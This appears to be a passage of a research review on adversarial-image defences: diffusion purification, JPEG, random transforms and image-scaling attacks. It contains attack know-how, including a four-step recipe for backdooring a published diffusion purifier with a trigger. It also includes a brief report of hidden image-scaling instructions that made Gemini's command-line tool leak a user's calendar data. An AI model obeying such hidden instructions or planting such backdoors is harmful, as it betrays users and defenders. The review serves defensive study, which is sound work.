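The opposing argument is that a test with fixed draws lets the attacker optimise against the exact noise the purifier will use. No real attacker can do this, because the purifier draws its noise after the attacker has submitted the picture. Du and colleagues follow this reasoning when they define the target as the average prediction over all draws.

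The answer depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a new draw causes an error on a particular picture with probability q, the chance of at least one error in M attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^M.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Average accuracy on a single attempt doesn't measure this risk. It is 50% if an attack always fools the system on half the pictures and never on the rest, and also 50% if the attack has an even chance on every picture. After ten attempts, accuracy is still 50% in the first case, but only about one picture in a thousand survives in the second.

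In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure with ten random purifications per picture. They found that 46.3% of the attacked pictures fooled the system on some purifications but not on others. For these pictures, a test with one purification can record the attack as either a success or a failure, and it misses most of the risk from repeated attempts. They give the example of a laboratory whose face-recognition login allows five tries, where an intruder needs only one success.

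They also designed an attack, DiffHammer, for this situation. Different draws may call for different perturbations, and following the average of their gradients may then work against none of them. DiffHammer estimates which draws a single perturbation could fool together and gives more weight to their gradients. Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with what they consider corrected gradients and also took a majority vote over the ten draws. The scores below are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the same type of classifier.

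| Attack | Average over draws | Correct on all ten draws | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, Wang, Fu and colleagues | 91.0 | 76.6 | – |
| PGD with EOT, Wang, Fu and colleagues | 52.7 | 31.1 | – |
| DiffHammer, Wang, Fu and colleagues | 42.5 | 22.7 | – |
| AutoAttack, Kassis and colleagues | – | 17.2 | 39.5 |
| DiffHammer, Kassis and colleagues | – | 10.2 | 38.3 |

Hidden noise protects very little when an attacker can try repeatedly. With corrected gradients, the system classified only 17.2% of pictures correctly on all ten draws under the ordinary attack. This is below the 23.7% that Liu and Wei measured when the attacker knew the draw, so an attacker with ten attempts at an unknown draw can succeed on at least as many pictures as one with a single attempt at a known draw.

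This measure is harsh, however, because even without an attack, almost a quarter of pictures produced at least one error in ten draws. An attacker could therefore sometimes succeed by resubmitting an ordinary picture. In slides about *DiffBreak*, Kassis notes that testing one purification overstates robustness, while counting any failure among several understates it.

The two groups disagree about whether conflicting gradients are a serious problem. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests, DiffHammer beat PGD by about ten points on average. Kassis and colleagues attribute this advantage to errors in how the *DiffHammer* code computed gradients. After they corrected these errors, DiffHammer and AutoAttack differed by only three images out of 256 under majority voting. DiffHammer was still seven points stronger when a single failure counted as a successful attack, but Kassis and colleagues attribute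 that gap to noise. On the purifier GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than AutoAttack under voting.

### What voting removes and what it keeps

A majority vote protects against draws that are lucky for the attacker. If each draw fails with probability 0.1, at least one of ten will probably fail, but more than half almost never will. In Kassis and colleagues' test, voting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 17.2% to 39.5%. Voting takes ten times as much computing, though, and an attacker can still succeed by finding a perturbation that fools the system on most draws.

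Voting over several purifications does not raise robust accuracy against an attacker with one attempt. Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 purifications raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8%. With their other diffusion model, clean accuracy rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, while robust accuracy fell from 40.2% to 35.3%. Lee and Kim found that combining several runs improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy about the same. Averaging makes the classifier give its majority answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong.

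Voting also makes scores more repeatable. When Du and colleagues ran the same experiment on 60 pictures three times, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 purifications.

The results with voting also suggest that at least some of the protection from randomness is real. When a system averages over many draws, its answer hardly depends on any one of them, so the attacker gains little from knowing an individual draw. EOT also attacks nearly the same system that makes the decision, which makes it much less of a transfer attack. Even so, Du and colleagues' second purifier kept a robust accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 23.7% for a purifier with the same type of diffusion model when Liu and Wei fixed the draw.

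A likely explanation is that averaging over noise makes the defended model itself more robust, as it does in randomised smoothing. Liu and Wei's estimate of genuine protection would then apply to a purifier that always uses one publicly known noise draw, and would understate the protection of a purifier that votes over several draws. However, the comparison is between different implementations, and the attack on the voting system may still be too weak. Du and colleagues averaged 20 draws per attack step, whereas Kassis and colleagues found that gradients kept becoming more stable up to about 64 draws.

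More randomness does not necessarily mean more protection. The purifier MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues suspected that the attack used in that evaluation had not followed the gradient through the guidance. When their own attack did so, accuracy fell to 25.8% with a majority vote over 128 draws, and to 2.7% if a single misclassified draw counted as a failure.

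Random noise also hides some changes much better than others. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adjusts the weights to cause errors. The resulting changes are smooth and cover larger areas, so noise hides them less easily than pixel-level patterns. Even with 128 votes, DiffPure kept only 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the change per pixel, so this result does not lower DiffPure's score at 8/255.

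Two adversarially trained classifiers did worse behind a diffusion purifier, though one might expect the purifier's noise to help them if it gave much protection of its own. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim found that one such classifier kept 69.0% accuracy alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps, and 53.0% with 200. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested another that kept 60.0% alone. Behind DiffPure, it averaged between 51.8% and 53.7% over ten draws, depending on the attack, and classified only about 35% of pictures correctly on all ten.

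## Whether hiding or changing the transformation helps the defender

Besides keeping random noise secret, a defender can hide which transformation is running, pick one at random, change its settings, adjust it to each input or retrain it. Transformations that follow fixed rules are the easiest to change, because a new setting needs no data and takes effect immediately. But a change helps only if it stops attacks prepared beforehand, and an attacker can often prepare for many defences at once.

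### Hiding the purifier

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, but not the purifier in front of it. The attacker could not query the defended system and instead ran PGD through a stand-in purifier and the classifier, which took about 2.3 minutes per image.

One stand-in was the light diffusion purifier already described. Another was a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. The table gives the percentage of pictures misclassified at a budget of 4/255.

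| Purifier actually in use | No attack | Attack prepared on light diffusion | Attack prepared on mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Noise and blur | 11.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

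An attacker who prepares adversarial images against the light diffusion purifier can therefore beat any of these defences more than half the time without knowing which one is running. Images prepared against the mean filter, however, succeed against DiffPure barely more often than unaltered images.

Secrecy helps even less at larger budgets. At 8/255, the attack prepared on light diffusion succeeded at least 97% of the time against all eight purifiers. A large perturbation can cause errors just by damaging the picture, so Wang and colleagues ran a harder test at 16/255, where the attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a wrong label chosen by the attacker. It succeeded on 66.0% of pictures behind DiffPure and 84.2% behind JPEG, while PGD on the classifier alone succeeded on 0% and 2.2%.

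These results also count against switching between purifiers at random. If a defender picked one of the eight at random for each picture, the attack prepared on light diffusion would succeed about 79% of the time. Always using ContrastDiff would hold it to 58.0%, even if the attacker knew the policy, as long as they still prepared the attack on light diffusion.

Hiding the classifier may protect more than hiding the purifier. Every defended system in the table used the same ResNet-50, which the attacker could study in full. In a separate test without purifiers, PGD prepared on that ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average, and the best of seven attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time. But at 16/255, that best attack reached 95.5% when prepared on a different classifier. Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew neither the purifier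 nor the classifier. A defender who uses a public model also cannot hide it.

### Why attacks carry over in one direction

Wang and colleagues use sensitivity maps to explain the difference between the stand-ins. These maps show where a purifier's output still responds to small changes in its input. To make a map, they purify a clean picture ten times and average the results. Then, for each of five random patterns, they move every pixel value up or down by 16 levels, purify the altered picture ten times, and average again.

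Let δ_m be the change in the average output at one pixel value under pattern m. With a threshold θ of 2/255, the map assigns the value

$$\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\delta_m| \le \theta \text{ for all } m,\\ -1 & \text{if } |\delta_m| > \theta \text{ for all } m \text{, always with the same sign},\\ +1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A 0 means that the purifier removed the change. A −1 means that the output moved the same way whether the input value went up or down, so an attacker cannot control which way it moves. The remaining places, marked +1, are sensitive, and an attacker can still use them.

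The purifiers' sensitive places all overlapped, but the stronger purifiers had fewer. An attack prepared through a mean filter can use many places that DiffPure smooths over, which removes much of the perturbation. An attack prepared through a diffusion purifier is limited to the few places that remain sensitive, and these are usually sensitive under weaker purifiers too.

The JPEG results count against the simpler explanation that attacks transfer between purifiers that work alike. JPEG, like a filter, leaves a clean picture largely intact, yet the attack prepared on diffusion succeeded against JPEG more than twice as often as the one prepared on a filter.

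The similarity scores are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues compare two maps by cosine similarity, which was positive for every pair of purifiers. But two maps marked +1 almost everywhere would score highly even if their few protected places did not overlap. Agreement on places marked −1 also raises the score, although an attacker cannot use those places.

If the explanation is right, a defender gains little from a secret purifier that is weaker than the public ones. Wang and colleagues recommend designing defences that are sensitive in different places, but have not built one. Attacks transfer less between adversarially trained classifiers. With perturbations limited to 4/255, PGD examples made on one classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, partly because these classifiers are hard to fool even when attacked directly.

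### Random combinations of fixed steps

A defender can also make the transformation hard to predict by combining many fixed steps at random. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) argued that individually weak steps can make a strong defence when combined this way. Their method, BaRT, draws several kinds of step, such as blurring, rotation, added noise and JPEG compression, from a large pool and applies them in random order and at random strengths. It repeats this for several copies of the picture and takes a vote.

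There are about 6.4 million ways to choose five steps from a pool of 25 when order matters. An attacker needs one perturbation that still works after most of these sequences. Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work, even after allowing for attacks that approximate missing gradients. In an article on the method, NVIDIA reports that the correct label was among the classifier's top five 57.1% of the time under attack.

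*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that much of this robustness came from the poor gradient used in the original attack. That attack used BPDA, with small trained networks standing in for the transformation steps. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, since its designers could not release their code, and tested it on ten ImageNet classes at 16/255. Every attack ran PGD for 40 steps and averaged gradients over random draws. The table gives percentage accuracy.

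| Gradient used in the attack | All 26 kinds of step | Only the 21 with a usable gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained stand-ins for most steps | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for every step | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The trained stand-ins did worse than assuming that each step changes nothing. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, while cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move content much further. The stand-ins had also been trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that earlier steps had already changed. Because the attack multiplies the gradients of successive steps, one bad stand-in can make the final gradient wrong.

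The five kinds of step without a usable gradient added no measurable protection once the attack handled the other steps properly. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore advise designers to use only steps with gradients, so that others can test the defence reliably. Their advice contradicts the early argument that a missing gradient is an advantage.

They then tried to build the strongest random defence they could, using 33 kinds of step with usable gradients and an automated search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each. On the same ten classes, this defence kept 70.8% accuracy against a standard attack that averages gradients, and 85.5% against AutoAttack. A new attack, with a different loss and a search method better suited to noisy gradients, cut accuracy to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the corresponding defence's accuracy fell only from 33.8% to 29.9%, because the standard attack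 had already worked fairly well.

The huge number of combinations did not stop an attacker with a good enough search. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' argument that a classifier trained to ignore random changes is also a more consistent target for attackers. Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training to the random steps, which helped on CIFAR-10, but the defence was still weaker than ordinary adversarial training.

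Using more transformations does not guarantee protection, even when the attacker is unaware of them. In *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2024), Liu, DiValentin and colleagues collected 33 transformations and tested them singly, in pairs and in random sets of five. As in feature squeezing, they counted an attack as detected if the classifier's prediction changed after the transformation. Against PGD on an ImageNet classifier, 9% of the combinations detected no attacks, and 32% detected fewer than half. One of the poor combinations had five transformations, including JPEG, colour rounding and a change of colour space.

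The choice of transformations mattered more than their number. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, pairs drawn from the four best transformations, all smoothing filters, detected 95% to 100% of attacks on average, while pairs drawn from the four worst detected 30% to 42%. Liu and colleagues recommend three strong transformations instead of five random ones, and report detection close to 100% for such sets.

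That recommendation is poorly supported as a defence against an adaptive attacker, because they tested the sets of three only against attacks on the classifier alone. They also give no false alarm rate, which matters because heavy smoothing can change the prediction for a clean picture too, and a detector could catch every attack by rejecting every picture.

### Changing the JPEG quality

A defender can change JPEG's quality setting at any time. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of changing it on 126 photographs containing text, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacker did not know the defence, but had prepared several perturbations for each photograph, including one designed to survive JPEG at any quality from 60 to 95. Lin and colleagues then added one designed for qualities from 10 to 95. The table gives percentage accuracy, with each photograph scored on the perturbation that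 did the most damage.

| JPEG quality in use | Attacker prepared for 60–95 | Attacker also prepared for 10–95 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.9 | 47.1 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 9.8 |

Lowering the compression quality from 50 to 20 raised accuracy by 19 points when the attacker had not prepared for such low settings, but by only 10 points when the attacker prepared for a wider range. About half of the gain therefore came from surprising the attacker, and the rest probably came from heavier compression removing more of the perturbation.

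The attacker did not need to know the quality setting, because one perturbation prepared for the whole range was enough. A defender who picks a new quality every day would therefore gain little against an attacker who expects it. The range of useful settings is also limited, since very low qualities make small text hard to read. Still, changing the quality takes the defender no extra effort and can weaken attacks that people reuse without updating.

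### Adjusting to each input

A defence could also adjust to each input, strongly purifying only those that seem to need it. SSNI does this using its estimated noise level, and DC-4, the fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, using its attention mask. Lin and colleagues compared both with simpler versions on the web-shop pages, against the unaware attacker with a budget of 64/255.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack |
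|---|---|---|
| SSNI, estimated levels | 90.5 | 56.7 |
| Fixed level 0.175 | 90.5 | 75.0 |
| Fixed level 0.048 | 91.5 | 33.3 |
| DC-4 with its mask | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| DC-4 without a mask | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| DC-4 with the mask over the whole page | 81.5 | 80.8 |

A fixed level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI did 18.3 points better under attack, and the difference was 17.9 points on a separate set of pages. Removing DC-4's mask made no clear difference. The gap was 3.3 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 9.2, and only 1.6 points on the separate pages.

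SSNI failed because it did not detect the attack. When the attacker used coarse patterns, which look much like ordinary picture content, SSNI's estimated level rose by only about 1% on the parts of the page showing the altered photo. Its estimates still had some value, since SSNI did 23.3 points better than a fixed level of 0.048, the average it chose on attacked pages. But a defender who can accept SSNI's loss of clean accuracy would do better with one higher level everywhere.

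This finding may not hold for fainter attacks. On the photographs with text at 8/255, SSNI kept 84.7% accuracy, close to DC-4's 87.6%.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* gives the best case for adjustment. Its system protects a detector that distinguishes genuine speech from computer-generated speech. An attacker alters a fake recording slightly so that the detector accepts it as genuine. The defence first purifies the recording v lightly, producing v̂, and checks how far the detector's score s for "genuine" falls:

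$$d(v) = s(v) - s(\hat{v}).$$

If d(v) is larger than μ + γσ, the system purifies the original recording again, much more strongly. Otherwise it passes the original to the detector unchanged. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d on unattacked recordings, and γ adjusts the threshold.

The paper measures the equal error rate, which is the detector's error rate when it is set to accept fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. On the detector AASIST, purifying every recording at the best single strength left an error rate of 20.8% under PGD. Purifying every recording more strongly raised it to 24.4%, because this also removed traces that reveal fake speech. Using the higher strength only on flagged recordings cut the error rate to 9.3%. This gated method gave the lowest error rate under attack in all nine combinations of detector and attack.

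The detector's reaction may be a better guide than the input's appearance, because an attack has to change the detector's output however ordinary the input looks. But the attacks also differed in whether they were built to survive processing. The audio perturbations were not, so light purification disturbed them and revealed the attack. Several of the web-shop perturbations were built to survive noise, blur and JPEG compression, so a light test might not have disturbed them. DiffCAP also relies on a network's reaction, and it did badly on the same pages with all five versions of its stopping rule that Lin and colleagues tried. The best version, which used the agent's own vision network, kept 35.0%.

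When the attacker knew about the audio gate and kept the change in score just below its limit, the share of attacked recordings that the gate flagged fell from over 90% to about a third. On the AASIST detector, the gated system's error rate under attack was then 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for rounding the sound values. On the other detector, RawGAT-ST, the gated system did slightly better, with 13.3% against 14.2% for both DiffPure and a fixed filter that keeps only a middle band of frequencies.

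These adaptive scores probably still overstate the gate's robustness, because the attack approximated diffusion with the identity function, which works fairly well for rounding but poorly for diffusion purifiers. The test also covered only 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. Adjustment clearly helps against an attacker who does not expect it, but there is little evidence yet that it helps against one who does.

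### Retraining for new attacks or new data

A learned purifier can change in ways that a fixed rule cannot, but retraining takes data and computing time, and how much depends on the design. The bridge model by Li and colleagues learns from attacks, so a new kind of attack may require retraining it. The owner of an ordinary diffusion purifier can respond by changing its noise level instead.

Adapting a diffusion purifier to a new kind of input requires training. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* fine-tuned a public image model on 55,001 spectrogram windows, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. The training set included both genuine and fake speech. A purifier trained only on genuine speech might make fake speech sound more genuine, which would help the attacker.

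Du and colleagues tested what happens without such retraining. They defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion purifiers trained on three sets of pictures, then attacked with exact gradients at 8/255. One of the three sets, CINIC-10, combines CIFAR-10 pictures with ImageNet ones. The scores are averages over 50 purifications per picture.

| Purifier trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
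|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 35.5 |
| CINIC-10 | 90.4 | 37.9 |
| Pictures of food | 82.8 | 7.7 |

The purifier trained on food pictures was only eight points less accurate on clean pictures than the one trained on CIFAR-10, but it had lost most of its protection. A defender who tested only on clean pictures could easily miss this. So could one who tested with a weak attack, since the same purifier kept 36.9% accuracy under BPDA.

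The CINIC-10 result is encouraging for purifiers trained on broad collections, but it does not show that they work on unfamiliar pictures, because CINIC-10 includes the kind of pictures the purifier had to defend. The 2.4-point lead is also too small to mean much with 510 test pictures.

The same caution applies to the web-shop results. Lin and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and the product photos on their pages also came from ImageNet. The page layout was new to the model, but the photos that determined the agent's choice were similar to its training data. The same purifier might protect a shop less well if its products were unlike anything in ImageNet. JPEG compression doesn't have this limitation because it isn't trained on data.

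## What can be understood and predicted about each kind

Supporters of hand-designed transformations cite transparency as an advantage, because anyone can inspect a rule such as JPEG. Transparency can mean that a person can read the rule, predict which attacks it will stop, or check what it did to a particular picture. JPEG is far easier to read than a diffusion purifier, but this helps people predict which attacks it will stop less than one might expect.

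JPEG's procedure is short, and a reader with the quantisation table and enough time could work out its output by hand. Some parts of a diffusion purifier are also easy to understand, such as the noise level, the number of steps and the training loss. But its output depends on millions of trained parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them how the network will redraw a picture. Some designs, such as image quilting with its large database of patches, fall in between.

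### Predicting what JPEG removes

Because JPEG's rule is readable, an engineer who has both the clean and the attacked picture can calculate which parts of the perturbation will disappear. Let c be the strength of one wave pattern in a block of the clean picture, Q its entry in the quantisation table, and d the change that the attack makes to c. JPEG rounds c to the nearest multiple of Q, which leaves a remainder r = c − Q · round(c/Q). The attacker's change is certain to vanish if

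$$|d| < \frac{Q}{2} - |r|,$$

because c + d then rounds to the same multiple as c. If c is 30 and Q is 16, JPEG rounds 30 to 32, the remainder is −2, and any change smaller than 6 vanishes. If Q is 99, as for the finest pattern at quality 50, any change smaller than 19.5 vanishes.

Lin and colleagues calculated the share of pattern strengths that met this condition in each attacked photograph or product photo, at JPEG qualities 20, 50 and 75, and compared it with the agent's accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.19 for questions about text in photographs and 0.26 for the web shop. Because each web-shop choice is either right or wrong, even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of at most about 0.87 there.

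The calculation is slightly incomplete, since it covers only the brightness channel and misses some changes that vanish because they move a strength towards the nearest multiple. The correlation is probably weak mainly because the share counts every pattern equally, whereas the model that receives the compressed image may respond strongly to a few patterns and hardly at all to the rest. An attack can fail to change 95% of the rounded strengths and still succeed through the other 5%. An engineer cannot learn from the JPEG standard which patterns matter to a particular model.

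A learned transformation has a better predictor. With the noise fixed, a diffusion purifier's compression rate and measurements of how large a change the classifier could withstand together predicted robust accuracy to within about six points. The JPEG calculation includes no measurements of the classifier. The two results are not directly comparable, because the JPEG calculation ranks individual pictures, while the purifier prediction estimates the average for a whole system. But they suggest that measuring the classifier can help more than being able to inspect how the transformation works.

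### Image scaling

When an attack exploits the transformation itself, a readable rule is much more useful, first to the attacker and then to the defender. The best example is shrinking pictures to the size a model accepts. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each pixel of the small picture from one pixel of the large one, so shrinking by a factor of four in each direction keeps one pixel in sixteen. Reducing a photograph from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 uses only 50,176 of its 802,816 pixels.

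An attacker who knows which pixels determine the shrunken picture can hide a second picture in them and leave the others unchanged. For example, a person may see a cat in the full-size picture while the model receives a picture of a dog. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated such attacks on commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and others, even though the companies did not disclose their scaling methods or input sizes.

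If S is the picture that people should see and T the one that the model should receive, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

$$\lVert \mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where ε is a small tolerance for each pixel value. The model does not appear in this calculation, so the attack would work even on a classifier that no adversarial perturbation could fool. The attack also ignores the usual perturbation budget. It may change a pixel completely, and it escapes notice because it changes so few.

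Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out which scaling methods are vulnerable. Every common method computes a weighted average of the pixels inside a small window, then moves the window along by the shrinking factor β. If the window is σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that can influence the result is at most

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

For nearest-neighbour scaling, σ is 1, so the share is one sixteenth when β is 4. With a window two pixels wide, the share rises to a quarter and the hidden picture starts to show. The attacker can lower the share again by sending a larger picture, which increases β.

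Applying this formula requires knowing the software library as well as the scaling method, because libraries implement the same method differently. Bilinear scaling blends neighbouring pixels within a window. The window is always two pixels wide in OpenCV and TensorFlow, but in Pillow it widens as the shrinking factor grows. When Quiring and colleagues showed attacked pictures to 36 people, the participants always noticed the hidden picture if the attack targeted Pillow's bilinear scaling. They missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow at shrinking factors above 5.

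*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling whenever the factor is an odd whole number, which someone who read only the documentation would not expect. With such a factor, the centre of the window falls exactly on a pixel, and that pixel gets all the weight.

### Repairing the scaling step

The same analysis leads to a repair, area scaling, which makes the window as wide as the shrinking factor and gives every pixel in it equal weight. At a factor of four, each pixel of the small picture is the average of 16 pixels in the large one, so raising it by 100 levels requires changes that add up to 1,600 levels. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against area scaling. Both always made the classifier give the attacker's answer, but they had to overwrite so much of the large picture that the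 hidden picture became visible every time. One typically changed about half of all pixels.

Area scaling can still leave traces of the attack that cause other mistakes, so the researchers also built a filter that runs before a vulnerable scaling method. It finds the pixels that the method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the method also uses. An attacker must change about half of the pixels in a neighbourhood to control its median. The filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. When the attacker knew about the filter, the filter still worked until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood. Changing 20% already left obvious marks.

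Quiring and colleagues rejected more sophisticated ways to reconstruct missing pixels because the security of those methods is hard to analyse. They call their success rare in this field and attribute it to the well-defined structure of image scaling, which they contrast with the complexity of neural networks.

Repairing the scaling step does not protect the network behind it. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the scaling step to hide an adversarial perturbation instead of a whole second picture. Their attacker sees only the system's final answers. The attacker picks random changes to the small picture, finds changes to the large picture that would produce them, and uses these to search for an error. To get past the median filter, the attacker estimates directions with a weighted average, because the median often stays the same when one pixel changes.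 This attacker could exploit weaknesses in four of the five scaling defences they studied, including the median filter.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, revived scaling attacks against deployed AI systems. The firm hid instructions in images that became legible only when the image was shrunk, and used them to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an attacker.

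### Two explanations of diffusion purification

Nobody can analyse a diffusion purifier line by line, but a correct general explanation would still help predict when the purifier works. Liu and Wei tested two explanations that many researchers had accepted. The first is that purification moves an attacked picture closer to the clean original. The second is that purification protects the classifier by making attacked pictures as a group more like clean pictures as a group.

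On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance to the original picture from 1.08 to 3.64, which contradicts the idea that it moves a picture closer to the original. These distances are equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 5 and 17 levels out of 255. The distance also rose to 3.08 with a version that only denoises and to 2.81 with one whose denoising is not random. On ImageNet it rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

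Liu and Wei then replaced the attack with random noise within the same budget. The distance from the originals rose from 1.00 to 3.60, almost exactly as before, so the purifier changes any picture by roughly this amount, attacked or not. It brought pictures closer to the originals only when the disturbance was much larger. With random noise of up to 128 levels, the distance fell from 16.1 to 9.3.

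The idea that purified pictures resemble clean ones as a group has somewhat more support. Liu and Wei measured the difference between the two groups with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained network finds in them and is lower when the groups are more alike. Purification lowered the FID, but that does not establish that the lower FID is what protects the classifier. The table lists the FID after purification and the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knows the purifier's random noise.

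| Noise steps | FID, standard purifier | Robust accuracy (%) | FID, denoising only | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.198 | 1.0 | 0.150 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.154 | 8.6 | 0.161 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 0.140 | 23.7 | 0.184 | 34.9 |
| 150 | 0.139 | 35.3 | 0.201 | 43.0 |

The standard purifier's FID improves as its robust accuracy rises, as the explanation predicts. But the denoising-only version's FID worsens as its robust accuracy rises from 3.5% to 43.0%. The standard purifier with 20 steps and the denoising-only version with 150 steps have almost the same FID, but the first has a robust accuracy of 1.0% and the second 43.0%.

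Liu and Wei also compared each purified picture with its original using CLIP, a network that represents what a picture shows. More noise steps made the pictures less like their originals by this measure, even as robust accuracy rose. A defender therefore cannot judge a purifier's protection by how natural its output looks or how closely it matches the input.

### Invented detail

JPEG's damage to a picture is also usually easier to recognise than a diffusion purifier's. If heavy JPEG compression makes a digit on a price tag illegible, a viewer can see that the information is gone. A diffusion purifier, or a learned compressor trained for realism, may instead produce a sharp, natural-looking digit that may be wrong, and someone who sees only the output has no reason to doubt it.

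The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. In Liu and Wei's measurements, the purifier's random noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as changes to the input within the attacker's budget. Much of the fine detail in a purified picture therefore depends on chance, though many of the random differences may be harmless changes in texture.

Lin and colleagues found that, on photographs containing text, purifying only the text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole image, while purifying only the rest had no measurable effect. The result was similar for the product photos in the web shop study. Purification does the most harm in the small areas that determine the answer, which is also where a reviewer would most need to trust the picture. Neither study tested whether people notice the errors.

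### Inspecting outputs and measuring behaviour

Supporters of learned transformations can reply that people do not need to read a network to check it, because they can look at its outputs and measure how it behaves. Trust in JPEG as a defence also depends on measurement, since people could not tell from reading its rule how poorly it would do against adaptive attackers.

Inspection works well against some attacks. Trail of Bits recommend that any system that transforms a picture should show the user what the model receives. This would expose their scaling attack, because the hidden instructions are legible in the shrunken picture. One of the Google interfaces they attacked showed the full-size picture instead.

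A preview is less useful for spotting detail that the purifier has invented, but an engineer can purify the same picture several times and compare the results. If a digit comes out as a 3 in some runs and an 8 in others, it depends on the purifier's random noise and is unreliable. Comparing runs won't reveal a mistake that the purifier makes every time. An engineer who saves the noise can also reproduce a run exactly. With JPEG, an engineer can trace each change to a particular rounding step.

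### Tampered purifiers

Measuring behaviour is least reliable when someone has tampered with the purifier. Training a diffusion model is expensive, so most defenders download one. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, showed that an attacker can publish a model that purifies normally unless a picture contains a secret pattern, called a trigger. The attack works as follows:

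1. Find one pattern r that makes several publicly available classifiers give a chosen wrong answer when blended into any picture x, so that the picture becomes x′ = (1 − α)x + αr. The number α sets how strongly the pattern shows.
2. Take an ordinary diffusion model and continue its training on both clean and triggered pictures.
3. Publish the model, and wait for a defender to install it as a purifier.
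4. Send the defended system a picture that contains the trigger.

The training in step 2 minimises

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t)\rVert^2,$$

where x_t and x′_t are the clean and triggered pictures after the addition of noise ε and ε′, ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise, and λ sets the weight of the triggered pictures. The first term is the usual training loss. The second teaches the network to treat the trigger as part of a natural picture, so the purifier restores the trigger along with everything else. The attacker does not need to know which classifier the defender uses.

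Accuracy after purification fell by more than 80% when pictures contained the trigger. The purifier still worked almost normally on clean pictures and ordinary adversarial examples, so a defender who measured both clean and robust accuracy would find little wrong. Inspecting the outputs would not help much either, because the purifier barely changes how a triggered picture looks.

When a tampered model served as the denoiser in randomised smoothing, certified accuracy fell by more than 40%. The proof behind the certificate still holds, but it guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change the classifier's prediction. If the image contains the trigger, that prediction may already be wrong.

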